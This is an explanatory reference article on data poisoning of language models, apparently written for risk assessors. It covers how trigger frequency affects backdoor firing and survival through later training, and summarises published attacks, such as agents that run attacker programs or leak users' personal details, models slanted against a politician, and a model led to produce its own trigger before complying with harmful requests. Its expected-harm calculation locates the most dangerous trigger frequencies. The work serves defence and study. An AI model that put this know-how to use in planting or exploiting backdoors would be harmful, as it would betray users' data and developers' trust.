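# Rare and natural triggers in data poisoning: how often a backdoor fires and whether it survives later training

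## What a triggered poison is and what later training can do to it

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Language models are exposed to it because developers train them on text that strangers wrote, and there is too much of it for anyone to read through. Developers would notice a model that misbehaved all the time, so many attacks tie the bad behavior to a trigger, which is a feature of the input (a string, name, topic or situation) that switches it on. The model then has a backdoor, a behavior it shows only when the trigger is present.

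Two published attacks use very different triggers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The poisoned agents would download and run an attacker's program whenever their input contained ten half-width CJK periods (an East Asian punctuation mark) in a row. Nobody types this string by accident, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used Joe Biden as the trigger. Their poisoned model gave negatively slanted answers when a user asked about Biden and normal answers on other subjects. Ordinary users supply this trigger themselves, so the attacker has nothing left to do after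 training.

Rare and common triggers each have a drawback for the attacker. The periods seldom appear in the data on which the developer later trains the model, so little there corrects the behavior. But they also seldom appear in use, and the backdoor does no harm unless it fires. Biden's name comes up often in conversations with a popular assistant, so that backdoor fires often, but later training data may also mention Biden alongside fair answers, and each of those examples works against the poison.

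The idea predates chatbots. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) attacked small text classifiers using rare words as triggers. They reasoned that a common word such as "the" would fire on unrelated inputs, making the attack easy to spot, and that further training would overwrite the backdoor.

### Kinds of trigger

A rare-string trigger, like the row of periods, almost never occurs in ordinary text, so someone has to put it in the input. A natural trigger is a word, name, file path or topic that occurs in ordinary use without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues also tested a natural trigger, which was any file path containing the company name Anthropic. A request from someone working on that company's machines could easily include such a path.

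Some natural triggers, called semantic triggers, depend on meaning rather than exact wording. Biden is one, since a question about "the president who took office in 2021" should fire the backdoor even without his name. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "semantic" triggers and "syntactic" ones, which consist of particular tokens (words or pieces of words).

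Untriggered poisons change behavior on every relevant input. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compares three triggered poisons with an untriggered one, which made a model favor one product over another or state a falsehood to any user who asked. Untriggered poisons can look much like semantic triggers, since a false claim about printers also appears only when printers come up. The difference is that the behavior behind a semantic trigger, such as a hostile tone, could appear on any topic but is confined to one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "backdoor" is a loose term for their own attack.

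### The stages of training, and where an outsider can get in

A model goes through several kinds of training before anyone uses it. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe these stages in *Olmo 3*. The model first learns to predict the next token in pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then goes through midtraining on 100 billion tokens that the developers selected for mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage after that gets it used to long documents.

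The remaining stages, which together go by the name of post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on requests paired with good answers.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its scores then steer the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the better answer directly.
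- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets the model attempt problems in mathematics or programming, has software check the result, and rewards success.

Some developers add distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs or from its judgments of the student's own answers.

Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on a forum, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while developers often curate and check their post-training data by hand. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker could use website comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much pretraining data, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted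 survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to discard poor pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus, which Graf and colleagues take from earlier work as enough for a backdoor, would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements would not work, because their text does not reach the crawler's output.

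Poisoning post-training data is harder but still possible. Yan and colleagues describe two ways to get poison into SFT data. An attacker can publish an attractive dataset and wait for a developer to adopt it, or work for a company that sells data annotation. Open pipelines use a lot of outside data. According to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million SFT examples in the Olmo 3 recipe, or about one in seven, come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

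Preference data can also come from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, one Qwen3 model wrote the better answers and a much smaller one wrote the worse. Anyone who had poisoned a model used this way could poison the preference data through it. A poisoned teacher model could likewise pass a backdoor to its student during distillation. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines this route, using ordinary words in a task's background text as triggers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives attackers fewer opportunities, because the model writes its own answers and software grades them. An outsider would have to tamper with the tasks or the grader.

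Later training means every stage after the poisoned one. Pretraining data is the easiest to poison, but a poison planted there must survive the most later training. An attacker needs better access to poison the SFT data, but that poison only has to survive preference training and reinforcement learning.

Instead of contributing poisoned data, an attacker may publish a finished model that already contains the backdoor. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure as well. Kurita and colleagues worked in that setting, as did Das and colleagues. Such attackers can tune the backdoor to survive later training, so these studies' results probably overstate what someone who can only contribute text would achieve.

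### Six quantities

The examples below are invented. They concern a poisoned assistant that slants its answers about one politician.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | The share of requests in real use that contain the trigger | Of 1,000,000 requests a day, 2,000 concern the politician: 0.2% |
| Attack success rate | The share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the poisoned behavior | A tester asks 500 questions about the politician, and 300 answers carry the slant: 60% |
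| False activation rate | The share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the poisoned behavior anyway | Of 10,000 answers about other politicians, 5 carry the slant: 0.05% |
| Recurrence | The share of later training examples that contain the trigger | Of 1,000,000 later examples, 400 mention the politician: 0.04% |
| Contradicting example | A later training example that contains the trigger and shows the correct behavior | Of those 400 examples, 350 answer a question about the politician fairly: 350 contradicting examples |
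| Survival | The part of the attack success rate that remains after later training | The attack success rate falls from 60% to 15%: survival is 25% |

Hu and colleagues base their main attack success rates on 32 attempts per prompt and count a success if any attempt shows the behavior. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer. But a backdoor that works on 5% of single attempts would score about 81% by this method if the attempts were independent. The single-attempt rate is the better measure for a slanted answer about a politician, because the damage builds up with each reader.

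Measuring false activation, when a backdoor fires without its trigger, requires test requests that closely resemble the triggered ones. Testing only on unrelated requests could miss a backdoor that also fires on inputs similar to the trigger. Yan and colleagues used "contrast instructions", which are requests of the same type about a different topic. Hu and colleagues reran their tasks with the trigger replaced by a neutral identifier.

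Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean the attack success rate after the change, which would be 15% in the invented case, whereas survival would be 25%. Survival is harder to compute when there is no earlier success rate to divide by, as sometimes happens. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) explains that success cannot be judged during pretraining, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse may comply with or without the trigger. The sensible baseline is then the first stage at which the trigger changes how often the model complies.

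### What a step of later training does

Training changes a model's internal numbers, its weights, in small steps, each of which lowers a loss, a measure of error on the current examples. Kurita and colleagues wrote down what one such step does to a backdoor. Let L_P be the error on the poisoned task, which is low when the backdoor works, let L_FT be the error on the later training data, and let η be the size of the step. To a first approximation,

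change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in weight space along which that error rises fastest. If the gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, L_P goes up and the backdoor weakens. If they have nothing to do with each other, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. They can also agree, in which case clean training strengthens the backdoor.

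A contradicting example is the clearest case of opposed gradients, since it trains the correct behavior on the same inputs where the poison trains something else. A later example that only mentions the trigger, such as one that names the politician in a list of election dates, counts toward recurrence but may correct nothing. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks corrects a backdoor directly only if the trigger appears in a task and the poisoned behavior makes the model lose reward.

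A backdoor triggered by a rare string is partly protected from later training by the way language models represent words. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and Kurita and colleagues expected training to leave a trigger word's embedding almost unchanged when the word hardly occurs in the data. But all inputs share the rest of the network, so training that never includes the trigger can still change how the model responds to it, and the backdoor may not fully survive.

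This trade-off doesn't always hold, because activation rate counts the trigger in text the deployed model reads, while recurrence counts it in later training data. A file path containing a company's name could appear daily on that company's machines but never in a general-purpose training set. A backdoor with that trigger would fire often at the company, and later training on that set would include no examples of the trigger to correct the behavior.

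### Two meanings of stealth

Papers on poisoning often call a backdoor stealthy, which can mean either that it survives later training or that it escapes detection by people or tools. Fendley and colleagues separate these two claims and divide detection further into how suspicious the poisoned text looks and how suspicious the model looks. They also complain that authors use the word inconsistently. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), for example, stealthiness is the share of a text that the trigger takes up, which doesn't measure whether further training would remove the backdoor. A one-word trigger that must appear twice in a 40-word message scores 5%.

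Rare and natural triggers risk being noticed at different points. A backdoor triggered by ten periods in a row may survive all later training, but the periods look strange to anyone who reads the poisoned documents. Biden's name looks ordinary in a training example, but thousands of users see the slanted answers it triggers, and one of them may complain. Das and colleagues hypothesize that particular tokens may also draw unusual attention inside the model during generation, making them easier to isolate than a topic, whose signal is spread across the whole prompt.

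How hard a backdoor is to detect also depends on who is looking and what they have access to. A tester who does not know the trigger would have to guess it, and the model can look clean until they do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of trigger phrases from the weights of small models without running them, though an attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

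### What the assessor has to find out

The threat a poison poses to a particular pipeline depends first on who supplies the trigger. If the attacker must supply it, the threat depends on whether they can get it into the web pages, documents or messages that the model will read. If users or their machines supply it, the attacker needs no access after training.

A trigger's activation rate depends on which users are counted. The company file path has a rate near zero across all of a model's users but perhaps a very high one inside the company, which is the attacker's target.

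To work out what later training does to the backdoor, the assessor then has to list the stages that follow the poisoned one, count the examples in them that contain the trigger, and read enough of those to see how many are contradicting examples.

The last question is whether anyone would find the backdoor, because where the defender should search depends on the earlier answers. If the attacker supplies the trigger, it is worth screening incoming documents for it. If users supply it, the trigger looks like any other request, so the defender has to watch what the model does.

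## A calculation of expected harm from a trigger's frequency

The formula below combines most of the quantities defined above to estimate how often a backdoor will fire. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from a published study. Some evidence goes against it, but it shows why the most dangerous trigger may be neither very rare nor very common.

Let H be the expected number of times a day that the trigger appears and the model shows the poisoned behavior:

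H = Q · u · s · exp(−c·t·N / K)

- Q is the number of requests the model receives each day.
- u is the activation rate.
- s is the attack success rate before later training.
- t is the recurrence.
- N is the number of later training examples.
- c is the share of the trigger-bearing later examples that are contradicting examples.
- K is the number of contradicting examples that cuts the attack success rate by a factor of e (about 2.72), which leaves 37% of it.

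Without any later training, the backdoor would fire Q·u·s times a day. The exponential is the fraction of the success rate that survives later training. Of the N later examples, t·N contain the trigger, and c·t·N of those contradict the behavior. This assumes that each contradicting example removes the same fraction, about 1/K, of the remaining success rate. If K is 200, then 200 contradicting examples leave 37% of the original success rate, 400 leave 14% and 1,000 leave 0.7%.

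### Where the peak lies

Suppose first that the trigger is as common in later training as it is in use, so that u = t. To find the most dangerous frequency, differentiate H with respect to u:

dH/du = Q · s · exp(−c·N·u / K) · (1 − c·N·u / K)

This is zero when u = K/(c·N), where H reaches its maximum of Q·s·K/(e·c·N). At that frequency, later training contains K contradicting examples, so 37% of the attack success rate survives.

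To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assistant receives 1 billion requests a day and its developer uses 1 million examples in later training, about half as many as Olmo 3's SFT stage alone uses. Let K = 200 and s = 1.

| Trigger's frequency in use and in later training | Firings a day if every trigger-bearing example contradicts (c = 1) | Firings a day if 1 in 100 does (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
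| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74,000 (peak) | 198,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,700 | 951,000 |
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 6.1 million |
| 1 in 50 | practically 0 | 7.4 million (peak) |
| 1 in 10 | practically 0 | 674,000 |

With c = 1, the range of dangerous frequencies is fairly wide, with firings staying above a tenth of the peak from about 1 request in 130,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the frequency of a rare trigger roughly halves its firings. Among common triggers, survival falls exponentially as frequency rises, and a trigger in 1% of requests is contradicted by 10,000 examples and practically never fires.

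Lowering c to 0.01 moves the whole band. The value could be this low for a politician whom the later data mostly mentions in passing. The trigger in 1% of requests then fires 6.1 million times a day instead of almost never, while the one-in-a-billion trigger fires as often as before. So an assessor can't judge from frequency alone whether a common trigger is safe.

### When frequency in use and in later training differ

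But u and t can differ. If t stays fixed, H rises in proportion to u and has no peak. For a trigger that appears in 1 request in 1,000, the backdoor fires 6,700 times a day if the trigger is equally common in later training, and 1 million times a day if later training never includes it.

The company file path described earlier is such a trigger. Timing can also keep a trigger out of later training. A trigger may refer to a person who becomes famous after the developer has collected the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mentions research on triggers that refer to events after deployment. Training examples from before an event can't show the model how to behave when the event comes up.

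Attackers can also raise u themselves. If an attacker puts a rare string on a page that agents read 10,000 times a day, the backdoor can fire up to 10,000 times a day, and t is still zero.

The mismatch between a trigger's frequency in later training data and its frequency in requests sometimes hurts the attacker instead. At about 7 million requests a day, a trigger that appears in 1 of 1,000 later training examples but only 1 in a million requests would fire about 7 times a day.

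Developers usually don't know the trigger, but one who did could cut the firings in the worst of these cases from 1 million to about 6,700 by adding 1,000 contradicting examples, or 0.1% of the later data.

### Published forgetting curves

The exponential form has a precedent in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, by Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026). They describe a backdoor's decay by the proportional drop in attack success after each clean training step, which gives an exponential if the proportion stays constant. But they tested their model only on a small image classifier, and they calibrated how long the backdoor stayed above 50% success (27 clean steps), not the shape of the curve.

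Evidence from language models mostly suggests that a backdoor's success rate drops quickly at first and then declines slowly. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German. Over roughly 1,000 further steps on clean data, attack success fell approximately logarithmically. On a logarithmic curve, success falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The same paper compared backdoors that all began near 100% success but came from different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Two exponential curves that start at the same height never cross afterward, so the formula wouldn't fit these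 results even if each backdoor had its own K.

Models forget ordinary facts in a similar way. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of OLMo models and tracked what share of the gain in the correct answer's log-probability remained. That share fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. (They call this a power law, but their equation is logarithmic.) They also note that earlier work on memorization and on learning a series of tasks reported exponential forgetting. *FOREVER* (2026) summarizes more recent studies as finding that forgetting is rapid at first and then slows.

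The tail may not reach zero. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) showed a model one special batch of text, resumed normal training and measured how low its memory of the batch fell. This lowest level, the "forgetting baseline", was higher in larger models.

These experiments measured forgetting without contradicting examples, so they don't settle what such examples do. But the shape of the survival curve matters a great deal for common triggers. A trigger in 1% of requests gets 10 million chances a day. If 1% of the attack success rate survived no matter how many contradicting examples the model saw, the backdoor would fire 100,000 times a day, which is more than the supposed peak of 74,000. Firings could also exceed that peak if survival fell toward zero slowly enough. If survival were 1/(1 + n/K) after n contradicting examples, firings would climb toward 200,000 a day as the trigger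 became more common, without ever falling.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, report results suggesting that such a tail comes from continuing to train on the same data. They planted a backdoor that made coding agents upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 20%. At the same proportional rate, another 3,100 updates would have cut it to about 4%, but on the same data it fell only to 17%. They then switched to data the model had not seen, and 3,100 updates cut it to 2%, close to the 3% expected at the original rate.

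So repeated examples may have little effect once the model has learned them, and perhaps N should count only distinct examples. The comparison is confounded, though, because the new data consisted of failed attempts at coding tasks and the old data of successful ones.

The formula also assumes that a backdoor's success rate cannot recover after it falls. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules lasted much longer. A backdoor with a low success rate might likewise remain in the model, and further training could restore it. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised attack success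 from 6% to 12%, though with only 100 test inputs this could be noise.

### Forgetting without contradicting examples

If later training never includes the trigger, the exponent is zero and the backdoor survives intact. Some experiments come close to this. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoored agents were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90% on one benchmark and at 100% on another. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 steps of training on about 20,000 trigger-free texts as a control, and the backdoors were unaffected.

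Other experiments contradict it. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning data also lacked the trigger, yet attack success fell to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that training on 100,000 clean examples reduced a backdoor's success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to nearly zero.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains some of the disagreement. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports that after 25 passes through clean data, attack success on a backdoored model stayed at 99% or 100% at learning rates up to 0.00003. At 0.0001, it ended at 0%, 33% or 69%, depending on another training setting. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting, and *FOREVER* makes the same point about the number of steps. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning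 Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that forgetting depends mainly on how low the fine-tuning loss gets.

This kind of forgetting can be included by multiplying H by exp(−N/M), where M is the number of trigger-free examples that cuts success by a factor of e. The new factor doesn't depend on u, so it lowers the peak without changing the frequency at which it occurs. If "close to zero" in the Llama experiment means 1%, and the decay really is exponential, a million examples would reduce the success rate to 0.01^10, or 10^−20. No backdoor would survive that, so a rare trigger's absence from later training wouldn't help the attacker. If the decay has a long tail instead, that absence could still help a lot.

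### How many examples it takes to correct a backdoor

The value of 200 for K was a guess, and the closest published test suggests that it is too high. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. About 1% of the training texts contained that trigger followed by the text's ordinary continuation. They found twenty training steps "largely sufficient" to suppress the backdoor. At 1,024 texts per step, that is about 205 contradicting examples. If suppression means that the backdoor fires 1% of the time instead of 100%, K is about 45 or less. The peak would then move to 1 request in 22,000, with about 17,000 firings a day.

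K can be much smaller when the poisoned behavior has no trigger, because every relevant later example then contradicts it. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests, and it then complied at least 92% of the time. Training it on 20 examples of refusals reduced this to 0%. Fitting an exponential to those points gives a K of about 4. The model had learned to refuse such requests before the attack, which probably made refusal easier to restore.

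Contradicting examples may not add up as the formula's exponential assumes, with the first example weakening the backdoor most. Bouger and colleagues instead saw a threshold in the backdoors they were not targeting. Attack success stayed high while the model's internal activations shifted, then dropped sharply once the shift was large enough. If the targeted trigger also had a threshold, at 200 examples, the backdoor would keep its full strength until just before that point. Firings would still peak at a trigger frequency of 1 request in 5,000, but the peak would be nearly 200,000 a day.

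The formula also counts only examples that contain the trigger. Bouger and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, even though the French trigger never appeared in the training data. In such a case, an assessor who counts exact matches would underestimate the correction. But all eight triggers were strings of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that kind. That would not help against a trigger like a politician's name.

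This calculation assumes that the later data contains correct answers. If a poisoned model wrote the answers, some would repeat the poisoned behavior and strengthen the backdoor, and c could effectively be negative.

### When one firing is enough

H measures harm only if the damage builds up with each firing, as it does for slanted answers but not for stolen credentials. If firings are independent, a trigger that appears in one request in a billion has a 99.9% chance of firing at least once within a week, even though it looks harmless in the table at one firing a day.

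An attacker who supplies the trigger needs even less. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent still had a 20% attack success rate after clean fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not change it. Someone who placed the trigger comment in ten unrelated projects that the agent worked on would have about an 89% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. This attacker's chance of success depends on the attack success rate that survives training and the number of attempts they can make before anyone notices, and hardly at all on the activation rate across all users.

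## Estimating how often a trigger will fire in use

The activation rate depends on who or what puts the trigger into the model's input. An attacker can type it or plant it where an agent will read it, or it can come from the victim's own computers or from ordinary users.

An attacker who types a trigger usually wants help that the model would refuse to give. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, tested an indirect version in which the trigger was the word "dormant" in one of the model's own earlier answers. The attacker first asks a harmless question whose answer is likely to include the word, perhaps about volcanoes, and then makes a harmful request. Software that checks the user's messages for triggers finds nothing. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the opening question got the model to use the word in 22% to 60% of attempts, depending on the model.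 Once the word had appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests. An attacker can start a new conversation whenever the opening question fails, and even at 22% would have about a 71% chance of getting the word within five independent tries. This attacker has little reason to care how often "dormant" comes up in other people's conversations, except that a common word might expose the backdoor.

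If the attacker plants the trigger on a web page or in a document, the firing rate depends on how often agents open that page or document. The attacker can also supply the trigger after a user's words have first fired the backdoor. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built agents that reacted to terms from a particular field, such as the names of livestreaming software. When a user mentioned the terms, the agent looked up the user's stored personal details and sent them to the attacker's server, disguised as a search. The server's reply could repeat the terms, so the backdoor could fire on later turns even if the user didn't mention them again. Counting the terms in users' messages would miss those later firings.

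Normal traffic determines how often a trigger fires only when the trigger comes from the victim's environment or from ordinary users. A company can search its own logs for an environmental trigger, such as a file path containing its name, but outsiders can't tell from public data how often that path appears on the company's machines. They can more easily estimate how often ordinary users bring up a particular word or topic.

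### Names and topics as triggers

Researchers used familiar names as triggers before chatbots became popular. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) made sentiment classifiers treat text mentioning James Bond as positive, and made a dialogue model produce negative sentences after the phrase "Apple iPhone". The poisoned examples didn't contain the trigger phrase, so searching the data for that phrase would not have found them.

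Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, applied the James Bond trigger to models that follow written instructions across many tasks. They trained on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each and put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of them. Then they inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks absent from training and measured how often the models classified those texts as positive. With 100 wrongly labeled examples, this error rate was 92.8%. With correctly labeled examples, which a person checking the data would probably accept, it was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. A negative phrase, "this talentless actor", also worked as a trigger for positive labels.

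A second attack by Wan and colleagues aimed to break the model on any task whose input contained the trigger. The poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, while the correct answers averaged 28. Scores on inputs without the trigger did not fall.

These results measure the attack success rate, not how often users would mention James Bond. The name was an arbitrary stand-in, and the tests put it in every triggered input. The poison also made up about 2% of the data (a hundred examples among roughly 5,000), a far larger share than the same hundred would be in a modern training set.

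Yan and colleagues used triggers that people clearly bring up. Their method, virtual prompt injection, trains a model to answer as if the attacker had added an instruction to every request on a chosen topic. They poisoned Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it.

| Topic and planted behavior | Poisoned examples | Share of answers showing the behavior, clean model | Same share, poisoned model |
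|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative tone | 26 | 0% | 26% |
| Joe Biden, negative tone | 52 | 0% | 40% |
| Joe Biden, negative tone | 520 | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative tone | 520 | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion, negative tone | 520 | 10% | 32% |
| Python code, an inserted line | 520 | 0% | 39.6% |

Of the three topics, abortion was the hardest to slant and OpenAI the easiest. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because the pretraining data contained a lot about abortion and little about OpenAI, then a fairly recent subject. If they are right, the most discussed topics may be harder to poison, which would offset some of the advantage of a high activation rate. But three topics are too few to establish this, and they also differ in other ways.

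The Biden figure hardly rose between 52 and 520 examples, probably in part because some test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, which leaves little room for a negative answer. To calculate expected harm, an assessor needs an activation rate and an attack success rate that refer to the same requests. The 44.5% applies to open-ended questions about Biden that ChatGPT wrote. Real traffic also includes requests such as fixing the grammar of an email that mentions Biden once, where the slant may seldom appear. An assessor who counts every mention of the name and multiplies by 44.5% would therefore probably overestimate how often the backdoor fires. Measuring the success rate on a sample of real requests that mention Biden would be better.

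Counting only the exact trigger can underestimate how often a backdoor will fire. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the James Bond attack on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and then tested parts of the name. The full name produced the attacker's label 86.8% of the time, compared with 42.7% for "James" alone and 40.8% for "Bond" alone. An unrelated pair of names produced it about 20% of the time, which is the model's ordinary error rate. "Bond James" was much less effective than "James Bond", and variants such as "Jim Bond" still had some effect.

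The full name added about 67 percentage points to the error rate, and "James" alone added 23. Many people are called James, and if 20 times as many inputs contained "James" alone as contained "James Bond", the first name would cause about seven times as many extra errors as the trigger the attacker chose. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on several similar names at once, the figure for "James" alone rose to 70.9%.

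### Counting a trigger in real conversations

The simplest way to estimate an activation rate is to count how often the trigger appears in a collection of real conversations, such as WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations from a public site where people try out and compare models. Usage studies from AI companies mostly sort requests into broad categories such as programming or writing, so they can help with a trigger as broad as Python code but not with one politician's name.

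Zhang, Guan and colleagues did this kind of count when they chose "dormant". They measured how many English conversation rounds (a user's message and the model's answer) contained each candidate word in WildChat and in two collections of machine-written conversations, UltraChat and ChatAlpaca. The last column below applies the WildChat rate to the invented assistant from earlier, which receives 1 billion requests a day.

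| Word | WildChat | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | Rounds a day containing it, at the WildChat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explain | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 53 million |
| python | 3.9% | 0.96% | 1.4% | 39 million |
| proxy | 0.26% | 0.042% | 0.020% | 2.6 million |
| dormant | 0.19% | 0.057% | 0.020% | 1.9 million |
| penguin | 0.089% | 0.097% | 0.065% | 890,000 |
| petrichor | 0.0042% | 0.0079% | 0% | 42,000 |

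At this scale, the word "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, would come up 42,000 times a day, even though it seems rare. It appears in about 1 round in 24,000, which is within the dangerous range from the earlier calculation.

The estimate also depends on which collection of conversations is used. "Dormant" is more than three times as common in WildChat as in UltraChat and nearly ten times as common as in ChatAlpaca. "Python" is about four times as common in WildChat as in UltraChat, perhaps because real users often ask for help with code. Machine-written conversations would have given a poor estimate for either word, but any of the three collections would have been adequate for "explain".

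ChatAlpaca contained no instance of "petrichor", but a word missing from a random sample of n rounds could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100,000 rounds, that is 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 rounds a day for the invented assistant. The limit is higher for real samples, because rounds from the same conversation tend to share words. One person who pastes the same prompt a thousand times can also inflate the count for a rare word, so it helps to count users as well as rounds.

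These figures need adjusting before they can be used as activation rates. They include words in the model's answers, so they are too high for a backdoor triggered only by what the user writes. They may be too low for a backdoor that can also be triggered by text from earlier in the conversation, since a word that appears once stays in the model's input for the rest of the chat.

Agents are a bigger problem for the estimate, because one request can lead them to read whole documents or folders of code. Suppose an agent reads as much text as 200 WildChat rounds. If each round's worth of text has an independent 0.0042% chance of containing "petrichor", the chance that the agent meets the word is

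1 − (1 − 0.000042)^200 ≈ 0.84%

That is 200 times the original rate. The true figure would probably be lower, because a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others. But a rate estimated from short chats can still be far too low for an agent.

A semantic trigger requires an extra step, because no list of words covers every way to raise a topic. The usual solution is to have a classifier, often another language model, label a sample of requests. Its mistakes matter a great deal when the topic is uncommon. If the classifier flags a share r of all requests, correctly catches a share a of the relevant ones, and wrongly flags a share b of the others, then the activation rate is

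u = (r − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a classifier catches every request about a politician and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 1.1% of all traffic, the true share of requests about the politician is about 0.1%, so using the flagged share as the activation rate would overstate it elevenfold.

Public interest in a topic also changes. WildChat came out in 2024, so its count for a politician's name may be badly out of date, although its count for the word "explain" should be less outdated.

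### Firing without the trigger

False activation can give an attack away, because it puts strange behavior in front of people the attacker never meant to reach. In the terms of the earlier calculation, with f for the false activation rate and no later training,

firings per day = Q · [u·s + (1 − u)·f]

When a trigger is rare, the second term can be far larger than the first. If the trigger appears in one request in a million and f is 1%, the backdoor fires about 10,000 times without the trigger for every time it fires with the trigger.

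Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, showed that ordinary wording can set off a backdoor by accident. They trained a classifier of film reviews with a full sentence as the trigger, a remark about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. The sentence looks natural, but few reviewers would write exactly that. It worked 96% of the time. Shorter sentences that mentioned only one of these details also worked, 94% of the time for the friends, 93% for the weekend and 40% for the cinema. A clean model made the same mistake in about 6% of cases. Plenty of honest reviewers write sentences like these, and the classifier would misread their reviews.

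To explain the result, Yang and colleagues looked at the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its decision. The poisoned model concentrated its attention on the trigger sentence, and even part of that sentence received enough attention to set off the backdoor.

Their "false triggered rate" is the average success rate of such fragments. It measures how often the backdoor fires when a fragment is present, not the share of all ordinary inputs that misfire. To get that share, an assessor would multiply each fragment's success rate by how often the fragment occurs without the full trigger. A fragment with a 5% success rate that appears in every tenth request could therefore be more serious than one with a 94% rate that nobody writes.

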